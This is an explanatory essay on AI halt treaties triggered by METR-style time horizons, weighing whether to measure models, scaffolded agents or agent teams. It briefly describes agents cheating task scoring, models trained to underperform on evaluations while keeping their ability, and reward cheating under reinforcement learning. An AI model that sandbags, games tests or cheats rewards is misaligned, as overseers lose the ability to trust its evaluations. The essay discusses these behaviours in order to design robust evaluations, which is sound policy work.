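# Whether AI task-horizon treaty triggers should measure models, scaffolded systems or agent teams

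## What a time horizon measures and what a halt agreement would do with it

A task-horizon trigger is a proposed treaty rule. It would require states to halt the training of the most capable AI models once AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person longer than an agreed time, such as a working month. The idea combines two lines of work. Since 2025 evaluators have measured AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, and since 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to slow or stop AI development.

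Any rule of this type has to specify which AI setup to test. Besides using AI to answer questions, developers give it tools, let it work unattended, and sometimes set many copies to work on one job. A single copy and a group working together may be able to complete tasks of very different lengths, so the choice of what to test can determine whether and when a halt begins.

### Models, scaffolds, agents and teams

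Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants her website to print delivery labels. She types the request into a chat window, and a model replies with code. The model is a trained network that turns text into more text, and it is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, to make it far better at practical work. On its own, the model cannot open the shop's files, run the code it has written or detect that the code crashes.

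A scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary software that supplies these things. It passes the shop's files to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the error messages, keeps notes, and repeats these steps until the labels print or the budget runs out. A model running inside a scaffold is an agent. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent, which may perform better or worse.

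An agent team is several agents, using one or more models, that coordinate to finish one job. In the shop, one agent might divide the work into an address form, a postage calculator and a printing page, which is called decomposition. Three more agents would each build one part, and a fifth would test the parts and send back any that failed. The fifth agent is a checker, meaning any test, program or agent that accepts or rejects finished work. The line between an agent and a team is blurred because some scaffolds let a model start copies of itself during a task, and the shop owner would see one program either way.

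### How METR measures a horizon

The standard measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

The procedure begins with a set of tasks. The original 170 were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each was scored automatically. The shortest took a person seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. Writing special code for graphics chips to speed up a share-trading simulation took eight hours, and the longest tasks took around 30. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January to 228 tasks, 31 of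 them eight hours or longer.

Skilled people then make timed attempts at the tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.

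METR's staff next build an agent by combining the model with a scaffold. They do some elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, on a small practice set of tasks. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The token limit is a rough measure of the computing used, and METR checks afterwards that it was large enough. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and rescore them.

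The last step is a curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half.

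The formula implies that an agent can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times in five, were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.86. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of 24-minute tasks, about 23% of eight-hour tasks and 12% of twenty-hour tasks. An agent well below a treaty's cutoff would therefore finish some of the tasks above it.

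The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks of similar length, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again, or running ten of them, helps on the tasks with mixed results but does little for the tasks it always fails.

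A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can complete, in terms of the hours a human would need for it, though people often take it to mean how long the AI can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. Another agent may run for a week and produce nothing. An inspector could not determine a horizon from a data centre's logs, because someone has to set the tasks and score the answers.

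The number of hours a task takes a human depends in turn on who does it. METR's testers start a task without background on it, as a new hire or freelance contractor would. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

### Why a thousand short tasks do not make a long one

METR's tasks are supposed to be coherent units that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. METR therefore counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for a few facts doesn't qualify as a long task either, because many people, or many parallel copies of a model, could each search part of the text. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone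 who remembers what has already failed.

When evaluators test one agent at a time, this is just a sensible rule for choosing tasks. Without it, the score would partly reflect how many copies of a model the tester could afford to run. When they test teams, much depends on how they interpret the word "trivially". Most large engineering projects fall between the list of mathematics problems and the tangled debugging job. A big program can be divided into parts, but someone has to decide where to divide it, settle how the parts will exchange data, and repair the places where they don't fit.

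Suppose a team of agents finishes a program that would take one skilled programmer 400 hours, although none of the agents could complete a task longer than about 30 hours alone. This could be described as completing a 400-hour task, or as completing a job that turned out to be a bundle of shorter tasks. METR's rule doesn't settle which description is right, because it was written to guide people choosing tasks beforehand, not to judge how a team later divides them.

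Both descriptions cause problems in a treaty. If a task counts as short whenever agents manage to split it, its measured length shrinks each time someone finds a better way to divide it, and a team could almost never show a long horizon. If every finished task counts as the full time a human would need, a developer might cross the cutoff by doing a lot of repetitive work. A test for teams would need its own standard for how divisible a task is, set before the agents start.

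METR times individuals, which works for tasks of up to a few days, but people do some jobs in groups. Ten engineers who build something in a month have used ten months of labour and one month of calendar time, so treaty drafters who set a cutoff in months would have to specify which they mean.

### The results of November 2026

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025. The two studies used different tasks, so the ratio between 50 minutes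 and 27 hours is only a rough guide to progress.

METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. In May 2026, it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was so wide partly because the set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a human would take. The new set can measure longer horizons, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of its human times are also estimates. His headline figure of about a working week, which he takes from *The Information*, is longer than 27 hours, which is about three and a half eight-hour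 days.

Models did worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers might use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving, as designs by recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR had too few tasks of this kind to support a trend.

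This weakness matters for a halt because most halt proposals are motivated by fear of AI that can carry out AI research, and choosing what to research takes judgment. A horizon measured on checkable tasks may greatly overstate what the same agent can do in a laboratory. Faisal reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam calculated horizons on employees' real tasks from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Those multiples depend on how Naam adjusted the data, but OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

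All these numbers describe agents, even when headlines use shorthand. Under the standing procedure METR described before the November update, it picks a suitable scaffold for each model. The choices include ReAct (a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting), METR's own Triframe, and the commercial coding tools Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). One agent then works on the task in each run, so the procedure produces no time horizon for teams to compare with those for individual agents.

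### Halts and what sets them off

In a capability-triggered halt, states agree in advance on a test and a cutoff. Training continues while results stay below the cutoff. When a result crosses it, the parties stop frontier training, at least until they agree that it is safe to resume. The trigger is the rule that starts the halt. It specifies what to test, how to test it, and the cutoff, which here is a time horizon. The unit of measurement is the model, agent or team whose horizon the inspectors compare with the cutoff. If the unit is an agent, the parties might also fix a reference scaffold beforehand so that every model runs under the same conditions.

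Governments that see no danger in present models can still agree to such a rule, because they promise to stop only at a point they have not reached. But somebody has to build a model with the forbidden ability before anyone can measure it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and finds that most set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is a first filter for models that may need regulating. The proposed thresholds differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵. Some proposals have several tiers. Under Bilge's, only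 a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers strict oversight of a developer. An international network of AI safety institutes would then audit the developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

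The most detailed draft agreement also uses compute thresholds. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, published it with commentary in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by present standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The halt would begin when the agreement came into force, not when AI reached a specified level of ability. The paper cites METR's work on long tasks, but as evidence that AI is getting better at pursuing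 goals.

A compute threshold uses the training run as its unit of measurement. Inspectors therefore don't need to know whether the finished model will work alone or with a hundred copies of itself, but the threshold also doesn't account for that difference. Scholefield and colleagues record a dispute over whether to also count the computing used to improve the model later and to run it. Agent teams work while the model is running, so a limit on training compute alone doesn't restrict them.

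Compute thresholds also go out of date. As algorithms improve, the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is true of their own thresholds. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. A horizon cutoff would not need lowering for this reason, because it is based on what the AI can do. But the tasks used to measure the horizon have to get longer as models improve, as METR's 16-hour limit showed.

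Many of the proposals also use tests of ability to decide whether a developer may train a model further or release it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing makes further development depend on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues include "long-horizon planning" in their list for such evaluations, but do not specify a number of hours. They also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Failure is evidence of safety only if the test used the strongest setup the developer could build, because a team of agents may succeed where a single agent fails.

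No agreement with a horizon cutoff is in force. None of the thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues catalogue is a time horizon, and neither are the two thresholds in the MIRI draft. Negotiators who wanted one would have to convert a research measurement into a legal limit. That limit would depend on the length of the horizon, which is less certain than its rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

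If the cutoff is 167 hours, a month of full-time work, a 27-hour horizon would have to double 2.6 times to reach it. At the November rate, that would take about nine and a half months and put the halt around September 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended a slower trend and expected horizons to reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031. Converting doublings into months also shows how far the details of the test can move the date.

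| Change to the test | Effect on the measured horizon | Effect on the date of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% (Kwa and colleagues) | about 5 times shorter | about 8 months later |
| Timing a project's own maintainers instead of contractors (Kwa and colleagues) | 5 to 18 times shorter | 8 to 15 months later |
| Systematic error in human times, as large as the spread between people (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times longer or shorter | about 4 months earlier or later |
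| Taking failed human attempts into account (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% longer | 1 to 2 months earlier |

The months are based on an assumed steady doubling every 3.6 months, and the second row applies a result from a handful of METR's own programming jobs to a whole set of tasks. Steady doubling also may not mean steady gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. At the task lengths relevant to a treaty, equal multiples of human time do seem to be roughly equal steps in difficulty, at least within the range of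 tasks in that set.

The unit of measurement is one of these choices, and its effect could be as large as any in the table. If a team's horizon were four times that of its best member, and both grew at the November rate, the team would reach the cutoff about seven months before that member would.

Suppose a treaty requires a halt when "an AI system" reaches a 50% horizon of 167 hours. A developer's best agent, tested alone, reaches 27 hours. The developer puts forty such agents under a planner and a checker, and the group completes half of a varied set of software jobs that would each take a skilled programmer 400 hours. If "an AI system" means the model's weights or a single agent, the horizon is 27 hours and training may continue. If it means the whole group, the horizon is about 400 hours and the halt should already have begun.

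## The case for measuring the model

The simplest argument for measuring the model is that the model is what a training halt controls. A halt stops developers from making new models, but it doesn't affect the scaffolds they run those models in, or the planners and checkers that coordinate a group of forty agents. If the parties measured anything else, a programmer could trigger a halt by writing a better planner, even though no model had changed, and stopping training would not remove the planner.

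A model is also easy to identify because it is a file. Anyone with a copy can compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. Inspectors who tested a model in March could confirm in June that the developer was still using the same one. The treaty would need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, since even a minute of further training changes the hash.

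Scaffolds are harder to track than models. Companies update coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex constantly, and anyone who can program can write a new one. METR needs at least a week or two for a horizon evaluation, so a scaffold might be out of date before the results arrive. The choice of scaffold may also matter less than it seems. METR (2026) found no significant difference in horizon when it moved two models from its default scaffolds to their makers' own coding tools.

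"Measuring the model" can mean two things, and they lead to different treaties. In the narrow version, inspectors measure a property of the base model, before reinforcement learning and without tools. In the broad version, they look for the longest task horizon the finished model reaches under any reasonable elicitation.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

The property with a serious proposal behind it is pretraining loss. During pretraining a model predicts the next token of a text, over and over. Each time it assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The loss is a measure of how poor the predictions are on average. For a text of N tokens it is

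L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e raised to the power L. In the example it is 2, because the model does as well as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers compute the loss on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it.

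In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. He thinks most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in prediction matters most. He also published OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out internal code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate now takes less than eight months.

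Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki proposes this as an industry standard, but states could write the same kind of limit into a treaty.

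A loss limit would spare treaty drafters most of the difficulties in choosing a unit of measurement. Measuring a base model's loss requires no scaffold, no decision about how many copies may work together, and no timing of human programmers. Better training algorithms lower the loss just as extra compute does, so the limit would not go out of date the way a compute threshold does. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developers can also track the loss during pretraining, so a limit could stop training before anyone had a dangerous agent to test.

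Nobody has a reliable way to convert a loss value such as 0.70 into a time horizon in hours. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The parties would have to pick a loss value and hope that models reached it before they reached the time horizon the parties feared.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

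Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using loss alone as a limit, chiefly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

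Kaplan's post compares the loss of several models with a capability score from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, the index uses item response theory, a statistical technique that places test difficulty and model ability on one scale, so that models that were given different tests can be compared. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

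| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. o3 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. OpenAI put more pretraining into GPT-4.5. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year of progress at the old rate, and it scored 10 points higher. A treaty that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, even though o3 is more capable by 12 points. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

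Four OpenAI models chosen to make a point are a small, selective sample, and benchmark scores do not measure time horizons. An early experiment by METR (2024) provides more direct evidence on agents. METR put several versions of GPT-4 into the same basic scaffold and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a broken one. The base model succeeded on 5% and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 on 30%. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. The staff spent only a day or two getting the base model to behave as an agent, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, all of the improvement came after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would not have captured it.

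The same pattern holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's David Rein gave rough horizon figures for much of that period in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Working backwards from the trend, he put the best models' horizon at about 15 minutes in mid-2023 and about two hours when he spoke, roughly an eightfold increase. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that growth.

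The loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit adopted now would probably constrain developers. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining would shift effort into reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make progress. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get the reward by cheating. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train.

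### Gaming, and why some would accept the limit anyway

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get. Under a limit, they would want the official figure to be high, and there are easy ways to raise it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model built never to produce the letter Z assigns probability zero to any token that contains one. A single Z in the test text then makes the loss infinite, because the formula contains ln 0, yet the model could be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones are possible, and honest changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, can look like tricks.

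Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable, even when reported in good faith. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and the second is already past the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The figures also depend on the test text. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested on their own code, and according to Kaplan only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

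Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, still support the proposal. They analyse a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think a competent third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. They also think auditors could read the training code and data, and train a suspicious model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They see gaps in the limit as a reason to add other limits.

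Larsen and colleagues have two larger worries. The first is that existing base models may already be good enough that reinforcement learning and other later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the cap. The second is overhang, meaning progress that accumulates unused. Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods during the pause, and a developer could apply them all at once if the limit were lifted or broken. They answer that the delay is still worthwhile unless the rapid progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good. They would much prefer a version that also restrained research on pretraining algorithms, and they rank the proposal below other ways of slowing AI.

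A loss limit is therefore a poor replacement for a treaty cutoff in hours, because horizons can grow eightfold while loss barely changes. It could more plausibly serve as an early warning alongside a horizon test. Pachocki himself wrote of "other measurements", and Kaplan would combine several, including one of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### The best horizon a model can reach

The broad version keeps the cutoff in hours and counts the gains from reinforcement learning, because inspectors would test the finished model to find the most it can do. METR's published reasons for measuring capability this way are a better argument for using the model as the unit than any argument based on loss.

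A model's performance in one ordinary product, with the settings the developer happened to choose, is weak evidence of how well it could automate AI research. A laboratory attempting that would put a good deal of effort into getting the most out of its model. In the AXRP interview, Rein said that METR's main concern was a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI does most of the work of improving AI. METR measures skill in software and machine learning to find out how close that is.

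METR (2024) gave further reasons in its guidelines on elicitation. A model can be stolen, published or altered by a laboratory's own staff, and whoever has it can then train it further. If the weights stay secure but many people use the model, some will find prompts and tools that the evaluators never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. An evaluator who tries to raise the score makes such cheating harder. This matters especially under a treaty, where a high score would stop a developer's business.

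METR's guidelines recommend that evaluators use the best scaffold available and report the highest-scoring version of an agent if they have several. They also treat failures differently depending on the cause. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused, the evaluator fixes the fault and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, the evaluator tries to correct the weakness on practice tasks but still counts any failure in the real test. METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

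### A model alone has no horizon

Evaluators who try to measure a model alone still end up running an agent, because model weights do nothing without software. With just enough software to feed it text and collect the reply, a model can answer questions, and the very shortest tasks in METR's set require only an answer. Rein described how METR could score GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a question about which of several files probably holds a password, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the file names. He said the same model "totally flops" in an agent loop.

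Longer tasks leave no such shortcut. Nobody can debug a complex system in a single reply without running it, so at the task lengths a treaty would be concerned with, the model needs a scaffold. The measured horizon belongs to the combination. "The model's horizon" is shorthand, and one way to spell it out is

H(m) = the maximum of h(m, s) over all scaffolds s in S

where h(m, s) is the horizon of model m in scaffold s, and S is the set of scaffolds that count as reasonable.

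The shorthand is harmless if all good scaffolds give about the same result, because the maximum is then close to the result from any one of them. METR's comparison of its default scaffolds with commercial tools suggests that this was roughly true for two models running as single agents in early 2026. The shorthand breaks down if some scaffolds do much better than others, because the maximum then depends heavily on which scaffolds S includes.

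S can't include every possible program. A scaffold could pass the whole job to a stronger model or a hired engineer, or contain a stored copy of the solution. If such scaffolds counted, the weakest model would have the same horizon as the strongest. The drafters would have to exclude outside help and decide how much expert knowledge a programmer may build into a scaffold for one type of task.

They would also have to limit further training. METR's guidelines call for at least some fine-tuning, a short further round of training, as part of elicitation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the agent under test no longer contains the file whose hash the inspectors recorded. If any amount of training counted as elicitation, all of OpenAI's later training on GPT-4 would count as elicitation of the base model, and the base model that scored 5% would already have had the ability to score 30%. H(m)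 for a base model would then include every ability that future reinforcement learning could give it.

### Copies, budget and date

The most important gap for agent teams is the number of copies of the model. Before every action in METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy advises on strategy, others propose actions in parallel, and more copies compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the best one. Claude Code lets the main agent start helpers at any time. METR reports the results from both scaffolds as the horizon of a single agent. A rule that allowed only one copy would exclude both, at least as METR used them.

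Once several copies are allowed, though, the definition doesn't limit how many. If the forty agents in the earlier example all run on one model, the software that coordinates them is also a scaffold around that model. If "an AI system" means the model, the horizon is then 27 hours when S contains only single agents, and about 400 hours when it contains the planner and its team. A treaty that named the model as its unit would still have to specify how many copies may work on a task.

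The choice of token budget is equally open. Rein said that METR's limit was around 8 million tokens. METR's scaffold comparison of February 2026 used 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When METR staff gave Opus 4.5 four times as much in Claude Code, its horizon barely changed. The exact budget matters little to a treaty if results have levelled off, but the budget at which they level off has changed over time. In METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, on easier tasks, performance had flattened by 500,000 tokens. A treaty that had adopted that limit would now allow a sixteenth of the 8 million tokens METR gave Opus 4.5.

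Drafters could tie the budget to the cost of human labour instead. Rein said that even on METR's longer tasks the agents were at least ten times cheaper than a qualified person. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a 167-hour task costs $16,700, and the treaty could count only agents that finish it for less. This rule would suit a trigger meant to address jobs and wages better than one meant to address runaway AI research, because a laboratory might pay more than a programmer's wage for work it could start at once and run in bulk. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive, and thought evaluators would then need to report success rates against cost.

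Evaluators also have limited budgets. METR (2024) designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars, much less than a developer spends on a frontier model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because better scaffolds, tools and prompts, and more computing during the task, raise the scores. A treaty body would find the best horizon its own staff could reach, which may be well short of what someone with more money or a better idea could get from the same model.

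The date also causes a difficulty, because programmers keep writing new scaffolds. S therefore grows, and a maximum over a growing set can rise but never fall. Suppose inspectors measure a model at 120 hours in January, and in June a student publishes a scaffold that raises the result to 170. If the cutoff is 167 hours, the model has crossed it, even though the developer has done no further training and the hash is unchanged.

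In 2024, METR proposed a safety margin to allow for later improvements. If the parties assumed that future scaffolds might double a model's horizon, they would act at a measured 83.5 hours instead of 167, which would bring the halt forward by 3.6 months at the November 2026 growth rate. Nobody knows whether a factor of two is right, especially for teams. The parties could also require old models to be retested, but then a better planner could trigger a halt, which measuring the model was supposed to prevent. Fixing the list of permitted scaffolds on the day of the test would avoid that problem, but the parties would then be measuring a model inside a specified scaffold.

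## The case for measuring a model inside a specified scaffold

METR already runs the model inside a scaffold for every horizon it publishes, so a treaty that named the scaffold would only formalize existing practice. Specifying the scaffold would also let a second team of inspectors repeat a disputed test under the same conditions, and let a developer run the test in advance to see how close its model is to the cutoff.

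Treaty drafters could borrow their definition of a scaffold from *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI on medical tasks. It defines a scaffold as three procedures: one selects what the model sees at each step, another carries out the model's actions and records the results, and the last decides when to stop. To compare scaffolds fairly, the researchers kept the tasks, model version, time limit and context window (how much text a model can take in at once) the same. A treaty annex would have to fix all of these, along with the scaffold's version number and a token budget. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such details, which also covers memory, rules for retrying failed steps, checks on the model's output, and the points at which a person must approve an action.

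### How the scaffolds in METR's tests work

Suppose an agent has to find out why a program sometimes loses customers' orders. In ReAct, the simplest of METR's scaffolds, the model writes a command, perhaps to print the error log. The scaffold runs it and shows the model the output, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer. Codex is a similar loop with a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions. One instruction, for example, is to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

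Claude Code also has a main loop and long instructions. It can start subagents, which are copies of the model with their own assignments. One might search the program for every line that handles an order, and another might plan the next steps. The copies that advise, propose and compare actions in Triframe are subagents too.

Triframe and Claude Code can both be considered small agent teams, because each uses several copies of one model on one job. Triframe's copies all work on the same next step, whereas Claude Code's subagents can take separate pieces of the job. Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026) describes a newer scaffold, Prime Agent, in which an agent called on 633 subagents during a seven-day run of the factory-building game *Factorio*. A treaty that specified "a model in a scaffold" without limiting subagents would cover both Prime Agent and ReAct.

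### Three rules for choosing the scaffold

The parties could test every model in the same reference scaffold. Differences between results would then come from the models, so this rule suits comparisons between developers, or between one developer's models over time. Zhang and colleagues accept such tests as valid, but point out that the ranking holds only for the scaffold used.

A reference scaffold goes out of date, and replacing it makes new results harder to compare with old ones. In January 2026 METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models under both on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes were within the margins of error, but when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria.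 METR also re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. A treaty body that never updated its scaffold would avoid these problems, but would end up testing new models with tools that developers had abandoned.

A developer could lower its model's score under this rule, even unintentionally, by training the model to work with the developer's own tools, which could leave it worse at using the reference ones. In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to fit the other. An inspector would have trouble telling whether a developer had deliberately handicapped its model with other tools or had only trained it to suit its own software.

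Testing each model in its developer's own best scaffold would remove that excuse. The results would be comparable as measures of what each developer can do with its model, and for a halt, this matters more than a ranking. But if one developer scored higher than another, nobody would know whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. The scaffold would stay current as long as the developer kept working on it, although each result would describe only the version tested.

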